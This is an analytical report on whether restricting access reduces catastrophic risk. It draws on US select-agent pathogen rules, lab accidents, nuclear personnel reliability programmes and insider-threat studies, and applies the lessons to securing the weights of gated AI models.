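After the anthrax letters, the government restricted access to dangerous pathogens and also spent about $1 billion a year on new biodefence research to develop vaccines, treatments and better tests. Federal agencies, states, universities and companies built high-containment laboratories for this work. These operate at biosafety level 3, for agents that can cause serious or fatal infections through the air, or level 4, for exotic agents such as Ebola.

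GAO found that the number of level 3 laboratories registered for select agents rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. The number of institutions rose by much less, because one institution can have many laboratories. The workforce also grew. Agencies had made their decisions separately, and none was responsible for working out how many laboratories the country needed or their combined risk.

In Sotos's survival model, total risk is roughly the number of actors multiplied by the risk from each. If every laboratory had stayed equally dangerous, more than tripling their number would have more than tripled the risk. The new rules would have had to cut the risk from each one by about 70% to keep the total the same. They may have done so, but nobody measured the change. Nobody knows how many laboratories held these pathogens before 2001, because they did not have to register.

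The rules may have helped despite the expansion, since without them the same money might have paid for just as many laboratories with fewer checks. Some institutions also gave up dangerous material. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001, days after the first death, although this may have deprived investigators of useful samples.

More laboratories could reduce risk overall if their research leads to vaccines or drugs that limit the harm from an attack. The people who gained access after 2001 mostly worked on defenses against biological weapons, as Ivins had. Whether their work justified the added risk depends on how much protection it provided, which can't be determined from the number of people with access.

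The number of registered institutions has mostly fallen since 2015, reversing the earlier trend, and 105 left the programme between 2015 and 2024. All three that left in 2024 no longer needed select agents. The number may well fall further because in January 2025 the government removed five agents from the list, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock but can also make people ill. Those three were the agents most often registered with the CDC, the US public health agency. A laboratory that worked only with those species can now leave the programme and keep its bacteria, which would reduce the number of registered institutions but not the number of people holding the pathogen.

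### The cost to research

Many microbiologists feared that the rules would slow the research that protects people from these diseases. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that the rules might leave society more vulnerable by hindering work on countermeasures.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman tested this fear in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, looking at the number of papers, their authors and the institutions that worked together. For some measures, they also compared the results with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules don't cover.

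The select agent field grew after 2002, with more papers and more researchers, and new authors joined it faster. More institutions took part, and they collaborated more. Research did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access to the pathogens, contrary to the study's expectations. Joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola. They decreased for anthrax research that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria, even though the rules should have interfered least with that work. Authors also left the select agent field faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella* research.

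The biggest change was in the cost of each paper. Casman told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and three afterwards. The average cost of a paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to $333,000. Across the two pathogens, the team estimated a roughly two- to fivefold increase.

The rules can't account for all of that. Funding also increased enormously over the same period, and when a field's funding jumps, each extra dollar often produces fewer papers. Some of the money paid for buildings, equipment and product development, which may never lead to a journal article. *Klebsiella* research had no surge in funding, so comparing the fields can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the money. The study is good evidence that the rules did not end research in the field, but weaker evidence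 of how much they hindered it.

When the government removed the five agents from the list, its animal and plant health agency, APHIS (2024), acknowledged that the regulations were effective at keeping the public safe but limited the amount and types of research into treatments and other countermeasures. It expected more institutions to study *Brucella* once the barriers were gone. In the same revision, officials moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 (Federal Select Agent Program, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, 2024). Lifting controls on common, less dangerous agents and tightening them on deadlier ones makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, since most of the burden can then fall on the research that could cause one.

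According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a policy announced in July 2026 ends federal support for "dangerous" research that makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible. Privately funded research can continue for now. Unlike the select agent rules, this ban applies regardless of who does the work, even to researchers who would pass any background check. The policy also tightens oversight of work with researchers in foreign countries of concern, a restriction that does depend on who is involved. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the policy defined the prohibited research too broadly and would weaken the response to future outbreaks.

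### Accidents by approved people

In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax with a chemical to kill it, checked for growth after 24 hours and saw none. They sent samples to other CDC laboratories, where people handled them with less protection. About a week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on the original test plates. Dozens of employees may have been near live spores, although nobody became ill. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported that the CDC stopped shipping high-hazard material in July and that GAO considered oversight of high-containment laboratories fragmented and self-policing.

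That same month, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health near Washington. The vials dated from the 1950s, and some still contained live virus. By international agreement, only one laboratory in Atlanta and one in Russia may keep smallpox.

A larger failure came to light in 2015. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been irradiating anthrax spores to kill them, then sending them to laboratories and companies for research and detector testing. Some spores survived, and tests at Dugway failed to detect them. Over more than a decade, batches that may have contained live anthrax reached almost 200 laboratories in all 50 states and several other countries. Again, there were no known infections.

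The people who made these mistakes were not trying to hurt anyone, and the CDC and Army staff had permission to work with anthrax. An FBI check would not have revealed that a sterility test was too short or a dose of radiation too low. The anthrax incidents also undermined the restriction itself. Staff released the samples because they believed them harmless, so for a time far more people had anthrax than were approved to have it. Anthropic takes a comparable risk when it relies on classifiers to make its public model safe to sell.

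Restricting access can still reduce accidents, since fewer handlers make fewer mistakes and approved laboratories have inspections and better equipment. In 2024, 69 people received medical checks or treatment after releases at 41 registered institutions, compared with 876 after releases at 190 unregistered ones. This difference reflects whether staff knew the danger more than whether they had passed an FBI check. Registered laboratories usually know what they are handling, but a hospital laboratory may discover that a patient's sample contains a select agent only after several people have worked with it on an open bench.

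### Did the rules prevent attacks?

There is no comparison group for measuring what the restrictions achieved, because the rules took effect nationwide at about the same time. The anthrax letters also changed much else, including funding, police attention and building security. Deadly attacks with stolen pathogens were already extremely rare.

As with open models, the absence of attacks is only weak evidence that the rules worked. Suppose that without them there would be a 5% chance each year of a deadly attack with a pathogen from a US laboratory. The chance of no such attack in the 22 years from 2003 to 2024 would then be 32%. It would be 57% if the rules had halved the yearly risk, and 90% if they had cut it by nine tenths. Even in the last case, 22 years without an attack would be less than three times as likely as if the rules had no effect, and the record can't separate the effect of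 the rules from that of other changes that made an attack less likely.

Laboratories had to report accidents and thefts involving *Brucella* because it was a select agent. Now that it is off the list, the programme will no longer collect those figures, so researchers can't use them to check whether accidents or thefts rose after the controls ended.

The rules have probably reduced the risk from outsiders by a useful amount. Harris ordered plague using a false letterhead, which would be much harder today because a supplier needs federal authorisation for each transfer and may send select agents only to a registered institution. Aum's failure suggests that blocking such purchases can matter. There is much less reason to think the rules have reduced the risk from insiders, because stopping a dishonest employee with a clean record depends mostly on whether colleagues notice. An insider was also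 the more likely source of the only attack that killed anyone.

### Where pathogens differ from AI models

Governments can intervene at more points with physical materials than with model weights. Using a pathogen as a weapon requires obtaining it, keeping it alive, growing it and spreading it, which takes equipment and skill. Someone who steals a model's weights needs computers to run them, but can send perfect copies anywhere in the world. Governments don't always use their opportunities to intervene, however. CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’* (October 2026) reports that GAO used invented identities, including that of a nonprofit organisation, to acquire four pieces of surplus federal laboratory equipment that experts thought could pose a biosecurity risk.

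Approved institutions hold the pathogen itself, which is closer to having a model's weights than to using Mythos 5 through Anthropic's service. An institution that leaves the select agent programme has to prove that it has destroyed its stocks or transferred them to another registered institution, whereas Anthropic can end a customer's access by closing their account. For a hosted model, the closest equivalent of Ivins would be an employee of the developer with access to the weights, and vetting customers would not catch that person.

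Many select agents also occur in nature. Anthrax lives in soil and infects cattle, and in 2024 laboratories reported finding select agents 1,484 times in patients, animals and other sources. Ricin, a listed toxin, comes from the seeds of a common garden plant, and several people have mailed homemade ricin to American politicians. Restrictions on laboratories can't stop people from getting agents from nature. Restrictions on an AI model have a similar gap when an open-weight developer publishes an equivalent model.

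Smallpox is a better parallel to a closed model. It no longer occurs in nature, and officially only two laboratories have it, so denying access could make a real difference. But that protection is weakening as more people learn to build viruses from synthetic DNA. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the select agent rules cover synthetic DNA only when it amounts to a whole viral genome, so they miss shorter dangerous sequences. A genome sequence can be copied as easily as a model's weights, although turning it into a virus still takes laboratory work.

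AI also changes much faster than pathogens do. Anthrax is about as dangerous now as it was in 2001, so officials can spend years deciding how to control it. They first sought comments on the latest changes to the list in 2020, and the changes took effect in January 2025. An open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits in less than five months.

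## How well does screening a small group work in nuclear weapons programmes?

In 2009, US biosecurity advisers advised against screening pathogen researchers the way the military screens people who work with nuclear weapons. The military's personnel reliability program goes well beyond a background check. Commanders keep monitoring people after approving them and can remove them at any time, which they did about 66,000 times between 1975 and 1990. As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authorization. But everyone removed had first passed the screening, so locks, codes and the rule against working alone probably explain much of that record.

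### Which jobs need certification

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022, divides the positions that require certification into two levels. People in critical positions have access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to misuse it, or they handle the codes that authorise its use. They include bomber pilots, missile crews and some maintenance staff. People in controlled positions, such as crane operators and convoy guards, have access without that knowledge. Clerks and cooks in the same unit need no certification. Commanders must keep the number of certified positions to the minimum the mission requires and review it every year.

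At the end of 2016, 10,603 people were certified under the program, more than half of them in the Air Force, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017). Another 36,464 Air Force guards met a separate standard with the same essential requirements. The combined total of 47,067 overstates how many people worked near nuclear weapons, because the second standard applies to guards at all Air Force bases, including non-nuclear ones.

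The Energy Department, which builds and maintains the warheads, has a similar Human Reliability Program for its own staff and contractors. Under its *10 CFR Part 712 Human Reliability Program* (2018), people who need access to classified matter and nuclear material before their full clearance comes through must take a drug test, a psychological assessment and a polygraph.

### From screening to removal

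In the military program, one person, usually the unit's commander, decides who is reliable enough. The candidate needs a recent security investigation, at Top Secret level for a critical position and Secret level for a controlled one. The commander reads the candidate's personnel file and interviews them in person. A medical officer reviews their health records and evaluates them directly only if the records are inadequate. Candidates also take a drug test and must show that they can learn the job.

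A commander can grant interim certification if the unit needs someone before their investigation is finished. Guards and supervisors must know who has interim certification, and two people who have it are not allowed to work as a pair.

After certification, the commander has to observe each person's behaviour frequently. Certified people agree to let officials look at their medical, police and credit records, and they must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Investigators repeat the security check every five years. Some people who work with nuclear command systems also face random polygraph tests.

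A commander who has doubts about someone can suspend them without starting formal removal, even for something as ordinary as a course of medication or a death in the family. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the commander can extend it to a year. To remove someone permanently, the commander must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews the case. Removal is mandatory for some findings, including drug dealing, severe addiction or any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks.

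Even removal can be reversed if its cause no longer exists. A person removed for alcohol problems, for instance, must complete treatment and a year of aftercare, get a favourable psychological evaluation and then repeat the initial screening. The head of the military service or agency must approve the return.

### What the removal figures show

The Stanford physician Herbert Abrams collected the Defense Department's annual figures in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) and found 51,199 removals from 1975 to 1984. At that rate, about 18% of people would lose their certification over four years of service. When the findings appeared, a department spokesman said the military was satisfied with the program (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1985). Abrams extended the series to 1990 in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991).

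| Year | People certified | Removed during the year | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Drug abuse was the most common reason for removal over the whole period, at 30%. Mental, physical or character traits accounted for 20%, courts-martial and other serious misconduct for 16%, poor attitude for 15% and alcohol for 11%.

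A high removal rate could mean that many certified people are unreliable, or that the programme is good at catching those who are. Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 certified people lose their certification in a year. If 50 of the 1,000 were unreliable, the programme caught 80% of them and missed ten. If 400 were unreliable, it caught 10% and missed 360. The removal rate is 4% in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to examine a random sample of the people who kept their certification and look for problems that their commanders had missed.

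A fall in the removal rate is just as ambiguous. It could mean that better people were getting in, that commanders had become lax, or that fewer certified people had problems. Abrams found no evidence of laxity and thought the main cause was the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Other evidence fits this explanation. Among military personnel aged 18 to 25, the share who had used drugs in the previous month fell from nearly 40% in 1980 to about 14% in 1985. Removals for drug abuse dropped, while removals for alcohol, which the tests didn't target, rose. The lower removal rate therefore probably reflected a more reliable workforce, because people knew they would be tested repeatedly.

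The 1990 figures show that 1,900 unstable people were removed from the nuclear forces over a year. They don't establish Abrams's conclusion that at least that many were serving at any one time, which depends on how long a problem went unnoticed. If commanders took three months on average to act, there would have been about 475 at a time, and if they took two years, about 3,800. These estimates leave out anyone who was never caught.

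Not everyone who lost certification was unstable. In early 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards it had previously removed or turned down, and found 2,628 of them (83%) eligible again. GAO notes that some of the original reasons had been medical problems that later healed. Excluding that many guards needlessly would be a serious loss when the Air Force was short of them, but the shortage could also have made the review lenient. The figures don't show whether the original decisions were too strict or the review was too lenient.

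No independent study seems to have settled how well the screening works. In 1986 Abrams could find no outside evaluation of the program and did not know whether the military had done its own. The department later revised its rules on training, peer reporting and repeat investigations, according to GAO's *National Defense* (1992). In 2017, Air Force officials told GAO that they had not yet reviewed how effective the new standard for guards was.

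### People who passed

Abrams described three violent incidents involving staff at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people were certified to work with about 1,700 nuclear weapons. In January 1989, an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower. For weeks he had talked about killing himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, but nobody reported it. That July, a technician who helped operate a submarine's missile controls murdered an elderly couple. The following January, another technician with the same job killed two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, and then himself. The Navy found that he had been known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered gun and say he was a trained assassin, but none of this had reached his superiors.

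None of the killings involved a nuclear weapon, and a cluster at one base is weak evidence of how common such people were. But in two of the three cases, people nearby had seen serious warning signs, which the program depended on them to report.

Commanders sometimes knew of possible problems and did not act on them. In 1969, an Air Force major admitted keeping three guards at work despite knowing about their psychiatric problems, because he was short of staff. Abrams also cites an Army company commander at a nuclear missile site who ignored a request for drug testing for three months, knowing that replacements would be hard to find. The program makes commanders responsible both for removing unreliable people and for keeping their units running, which gives them a reason to overlook problems when staff are scarce.

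### Lessons from other guarded places

Nuclear programmes have had few serious insider cases, so researchers also study thefts and sabotage elsewhere. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) draws on cases from banks, casinos, drug manufacturers, intelligence agencies and political leaders' bodyguards as well as nuclear sites. Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In 1992, for example, Leonid Smirnov, a trusted long-time employee, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant. In the other thefts, nobody noticed the material being taken, which also suggests an insider.

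This means that the remaining thefts are mostly of a kind that fences can't stop. Nearly all the danger doesn't necessarily come from insiders, though, because fences and armed guards may have kept outsiders away so well that only insiders succeeded.

People hired to prevent theft sometimes steal. In a RAND database of insider crimes at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards were responsible for 41% of the thefts. About 10% of the crimes in the database were conspiracies among insiders. These figures are useful warnings, but the database is small. Schouten (2019), in *NC3 Insider Threats*, gives its size as 62 cases, collected by 1990. The figures also don't show whether guards were more likely to steal than other staff, because that depends on what share of the staff were guards.

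The guide cites a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, which found that supervisors or colleagues had noticed concerning behaviour beforehand in 97% of cases. Schouten traces the figure to 49 cases. It doesn't establish that alert colleagues could prevent almost all sabotage, because the study looked only at saboteurs and doesn't show how many harmless employees behave in similar ways. As with psychological screening of pathogen researchers, false alarms could far outnumber real threats.

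Colleagues often don't report even alarming behaviour. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen arrested in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda, had earlier worked at five US nuclear power plants. He had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required them to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did. Schouten cites a survey at an energy company in which staff were less likely to act if the person was senior to them, if they doubted their report would stay confidential or if they didn't know how to make one. Employers can fix the last two problems fairly cheaply.

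Screening at entry is also limited because people change. Schouten thinks most insiders develop their motives after joining, so even a perfect check on the first day would miss them. Common motives also change over time. In a Defense Department study of Americans who spied, 74% of those who began in the 1980s did it only for money, compared with 7% of those who began between 1990 and 2007. More than half of the later group had divided loyalties. Checks for debt and unexplained wealth would have been much better at catching the earlier spies than the later ones.

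Even a loyal employee can become an insider under coercion, which background checks cannot prevent. The vault at the Northern Bank in Belfast took two managers to open. In 2004, thieves held both managers' families hostage and took £26 million.

### Minot and Malmstrom

The best-known failures of the US nuclear forces this century involved people who meant no harm. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber due to carry them to Louisiana for disposal. All 12 should have had dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. The aircraft stood overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require before flying to Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before a crew there noticed the mistake, and until then nobody knew the warheads were missing.

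Several crews were supposed to check the missiles before the flight, but the checks weren't independent, because each crew assumed that the one before it had done its job. If they had been independent, four checks that each missed one mistake in ten would together have missed only one in 10,000. A member of the bomber's crew looked only at the missiles under one wing, which were the harmless ones. The Air Force removed several commanders and decertified dozens of airmen. It had screened them for drug use, debt and mental illness, but that screening would not have revealed that they had become used to skipping steps.

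In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests, in some cases by texting one another the answers. By the end of the month it had suspended more than 90 officers, about half of the base's launch crews. Some had cheated, and others had known about it and kept quiet. Investigators discovered the cheating only because they were looking into drug possession by some of the same officers.

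The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed they needed perfect scores to be promoted. Many could have passed honestly, so the cheating doesn't prove that they were incompetent. But it shows how peer reporting can fail once half the group has something to hide. Commanders had also been judging reliability partly by test scores that meant very little.

Something similar had happened at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee where the Energy Department stores enriched uranium. For years, managers at the company that guarded the plant told the guards in advance which buildings mock attacks would target. The guards earned "outstanding" ratings, and the company received $2.2 million in bonuses, according to Bunn and Sagan. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences there because the guards had grown tired of false alarms.

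Minor lapses were common too. Chatham House mentions several US misconduct cases reported in 2013, including an officer caught sleeping with a door open, against the rules. It links such lapses to the repetitive work. Careful people become less careful when nothing happens in a missile bunker most days.

Two reviews ordered by the Defense Department in 2014 found that the reliability program was contributing to the problem. It was too complex, and inspections were so frequent and intrusive that units concentrated on preparing for them instead of on whether their people were reliable. Inspectors now spend less time auditing paperwork and more time asking staff how they would handle particular situations.

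### The two-person rule

Because screening misses people, the military doesn't allow anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Two authorised people must be present, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule also covers launches. In the 1980s, firing a land-based missile took four officers in two underground control centres, even after the authorisation code arrived. Any other control centre in the squadron could send a command to stop the launch.

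Suppose that one person in 1,000 would misuse a weapon if they could. If the military pairs people at random and their intentions are independent, only one pair in a million would consist of two such people, and nobody has to identify the dangerous person for this to work. But if a dangerous person could persuade, trick or coerce their partner one time in ten, about one pair in 5,000 would be a threat. That is 200 times the rate for pairs in which both people are dangerous, but still a fifth of the rate for people working alone.

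Only 10% of the crimes in the RAND database were conspiracies, but a two-person rule would probably have stopped fewer than the other 90%. Most thieves in the database didn't need an inside accomplice, and some would have looked for one if they had. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her in 1984.

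The rule is also weak against shared mistakes. Dumas (2001) points out that moving responsibility from individuals to groups does not by itself protect against error, illness or malice. The Minot crews, for example, worked in teams and made their mistake together.

### Screening or locks?

The military treats screening as one layer among several. *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), the Department of Defense and Department of Energy's annual report to the president for 1988, covers personnel reliability separately from "use control", the measures that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. The best-known measure is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code.

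The absence of any known unauthorised detonation is more informative than the uneventful record of open-weight models, because it covers far more people over a far longer period. Abrams's figures add up to about 1.65 million person-years of certified service between 1975 and 1990. If each person had had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an unauthorised detonation, the chance of seeing none would have been about 19%. At ten in a million, it would have been practically zero. The yearly risk per person, which is similar to P in Sotos's survival model, was therefore probably below about two in a million.

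However, it measures the whole system, and most of the evidence suggests that screening at entry was not the decisive part. All of the roughly 66,000 removals involved people who had passed that screening and then worked with nuclear weapons for weeks or years. None of them set off a weapon, either because they were not dangerous in that way or because something else stopped them. In both cases, keeping them out from the start would not have changed the number of detonations.

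Other countries offer a rough comparison. The table gives their arrangements around 1990, as Abrams described them.

| Country | Screening for nuclear work | Locks and other barriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Reliability program | Coded locks on many weapons, but not on submarine missiles |
| Soviet Union | Unpublished, probably similar | Electronic locks on long-range weapons |
| France | Clearance, psychological test and two examinations a year | Apparently coded locks |
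| Britain | Nothing beyond normal military checks | No coded locks |
| China | Background and political reliability | No known coded locks, but missiles stood without warheads and took two hours to launch |

Britain had no special screening or coded locks, yet it never had an unauthorised detonation. This is evidence that special screening isn't indispensable, though weak evidence because Britain's arsenal was small. American submarines are a better test of what people can achieve without locks. A captain and several officers could physically launch missiles without a code from outside. The Navy claimed that at least 30 members of the crew had to cooperate, although others thought the number was lower. No crew made an unauthorised launch in decades of patrols. Screening may have helped, but so did the need for many people to agree. In 1994 the government decided to add coded controls to the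 submarines, which suggests that it did not want to depend on the crews alone.

Even so, screening probably made other safeguards, such as locks and two-person rules, more dependable, though it would have been a poor substitute for them. Those safeguards work best when few people want to defeat them, since each additional willing person makes it easier to find an accomplice. Drug testing also appears to have reduced drug use in the workforce, and continuous evaluation let commanders take tens of thousands of people off duty for problems that could have led to accidents.

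The reliability program did much worse at protecting secrets. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who served on a missile submarine, was certified under the program and began selling classified documents to the Soviet Union in 1968. The FBI arrested him in 1985, after his former wife reported him. Walker could copy documents he was authorised to see without the launch code or second officer needed to fire a missile. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case, likewise worked alone at night with material he was approved to use.

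Stealing a model's weights is closer to what Walker did than to launching a missile. A developer can require two people to approve any export of the weights and limit how fast data leaves its servers, to prevent one insider from taking a copy. A two-person rule is harder to apply to the customers of a gated release, because a vetted engineer with a valid account can normally use the model with nobody beside them to notice what they ask for.

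## Does a smaller circle make the insider problem better or worse?

Limiting access to a model leaves fewer people who could steal or misuse it. It also makes each remaining person more powerful and a more valuable target for spies and thieves. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how many people it takes to do damage. One person can be enough to copy a model's weights, so few people should be able to reach them. But protecting the weights also takes staff, and too few staff can make theft easier. At AI companies so far, contractors, suppliers and partner organisations have caused at least as much trouble as the developers' own staff.

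### Fewer traitors but better targets

Some insiders act on their own, others because somebody recruited, bribed or threatened them. Shrinking the group reduces the risk from the first kind much more than from the second.

Suppose 1,000 people can reach the weights of a restricted model, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of deciding alone to steal them. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 9.5%. Suppose also that a foreign intelligence service approaches ten of these people a year, and each approach has a 1% chance of working. That creates a separate 9.6% chance of theft, and the combined chance is 18.2%.

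If the company cuts the group to 50, the chance that someone steals the weights on their own initiative falls to 0.5%. The intelligence service can still approach ten people, so the combined chance of theft falls only to 10%. If the restriction made the model so desirable that the service approached 20 people instead, the combined chance would be 18.6%, slightly higher than before the cut.

These figures are invented, and they leave out some advantages of a small group. A company can pay 50 people well, get to know them and ask them regularly about suspicious contacts. But spies need only one recruit, however many people have access, so cutting access twentyfold can reduce the danger from spies by much less than that.

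When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* warned that concentrating such a model in one company concentrated risk, because the incentive to steal its weights had risen sharply. Much of that incentive came from the model's abilities and would have existed even if anyone could have bought access. The restriction added to it, since a criminal could not simply subscribe. This added incentive lasts only until similar models are available elsewhere. Now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a thief has much less to gain from stealing Mythos Preview than in April.

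### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. Extra guards are a form of redundancy, like the spare components engineers often add so that a machine keeps working if one fails. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure in three ways.

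Extra components can introduce common-mode errors, which are failures that bring down the whole system. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Likewise, each added guard might help the attackers. Guards may also make less effort because they expect a colleague to deal with any problem, and a larger guard force can make managers overconfident, so that they take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

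### Bunn's reply

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed that Sagan's figures for shirking depended heavily on one assumption. Matthew Bunn, who later wrote a guide to insider threats with Sagan, accepted that guards affect one another's performance. He also added concerns of his own, such as rushed background checks and tired guards working longer hours.

In Sagan's example, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If n guards act independently and each has a chance e of stopping the attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. Two guards, at 60% each, stop 84% of attacks. Six guards stop none, because each guard's chance has fallen to zero.

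When Bunn multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.95 for each added guard, instead of subtracting from it, security rose to nearly 100% and stayed there well beyond 15 guards. In another version, a lone guard is only 10% effective, and each added guard, up to the tenth, makes everyone 20% more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a serious attack because they would be outgunned, but they might stay if there were more of them.

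| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Start at 10%, multiply by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99.5% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Bunn found multiplication more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that six guards are useless. That is a good reason to reject the collapse at six, but it doesn't rule out a slower decline. With a multiplier of 0.85, 15 guards stop only 70% of attacks, fewer than one guard would stop alone. Nobody had published data on the size of the effect, and Bunn proposed measuring it in mock attacks. Such tests can mislead, as they did at Y-12, where guards learned the targets in advance.

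Bunn also answered the argument about traitors. A larger force has enough people to apply a two-person rule to critical tasks, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. A larger force can also survive a betrayal. If one guard joins three attackers, a force of five is left with four guards against four attackers, while a force of 20 still has 19 against four.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), a later simulation study, supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. It found that traitors could make a growing guard force less secure and that shirking made this worse. Overconfidence did not cause the decline in security, but it left the system more vulnerable to traitors. An earlier version of the simulation assumed that managers' capacity to supervise stayed fixed as they hired more guards, which made each guard easier to recruit. The decline therefore follows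 partly from that assumption. The result is a reason not to hire faster than supervision can grow, but it does not show that large guard forces are generally unsafe.

### What carries over to AI models

Sagan and Bunn were writing about guards. Most people with access to an AI model use it but don't protect it, so adding users doesn't make it safer from a traitor. Bunn's argument for more guards applies to the people who protect the model, such as security engineers and the staff who approve exports of the weights.

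If each person has a 1% chance of being disloyal, a group of five has a 4.9% chance of including at least one disloyal person, and a group of 20 has an 18.2% chance. If anyone in the group can copy the weights alone, the risk is almost four times as high with the larger group. But if three people must approve every copy, the group of 20 has only a 0.1% chance of including enough disloyal members to approve one. A group of five would be safer still, at about 0.001%, but might not always have three people available. The company needs enough people to make the rule workable, and each person with access beyond that number adds risk.

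The shirking problem also applies to customers of a gated release. Anthropic relies on companies in its Red Team tier to check their own employees, and those companies may assume Anthropic's monitoring will catch anyone they miss. Each could then try less hard than if it were solely responsible. Overconfidence is also a risk, because Anthropic relaxes the model's safeguards for customers it has vetted. If the vetting is weaker than Anthropic believes, a dishonest employee of an approved customer can do more harm than an ordinary subscriber.

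A small group may also trust its members too much. Bunn and Sagan warn managers about the "halo effect", the tendency to assume that someone likeable is also trustworthy. In 2011, a trusted guard killed Ahmed Wali Karzai, a half-brother of Afghanistan's president, after working for the Karzai family for seven years.

### How secure are the weights?

Bunn objected to describing a guard force as, say, 90% effective without specifying the attackers, because a force that can beat three attackers may lose to ten. US nuclear sites plan their defences against an attacker of a defined size and skill. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, takes a similar approach to AI. It identifies 38 kinds of attack that could be used to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

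| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts for several months, with up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
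| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, with up to $1 billion |

RAND recommended keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to the weights. It also recommended programmes to detect insider threats, limits on what the systems running a model can send out, and independent teams to test the defences.

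The insider category at SL3 is very broad. A resentful employee acting alone might fit there, but SL3 is unlikely to be enough against an employee who works for an intelligence service and can draw on its money, tools and patience. RAND considered SL5 unattainable at the time and thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

Developers have since used these levels or set comparable goals. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends stronger RAND levels as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls alongside Claude Opus 4, including two-person authorisation for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. But earlier that month it had amended its policy so that the security standard behind these controls did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working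 for a state. This exemption may have been realistic, but it covered the insiders a scarce and valuable model is most likely to attract.

### Leaks through approved outsiders

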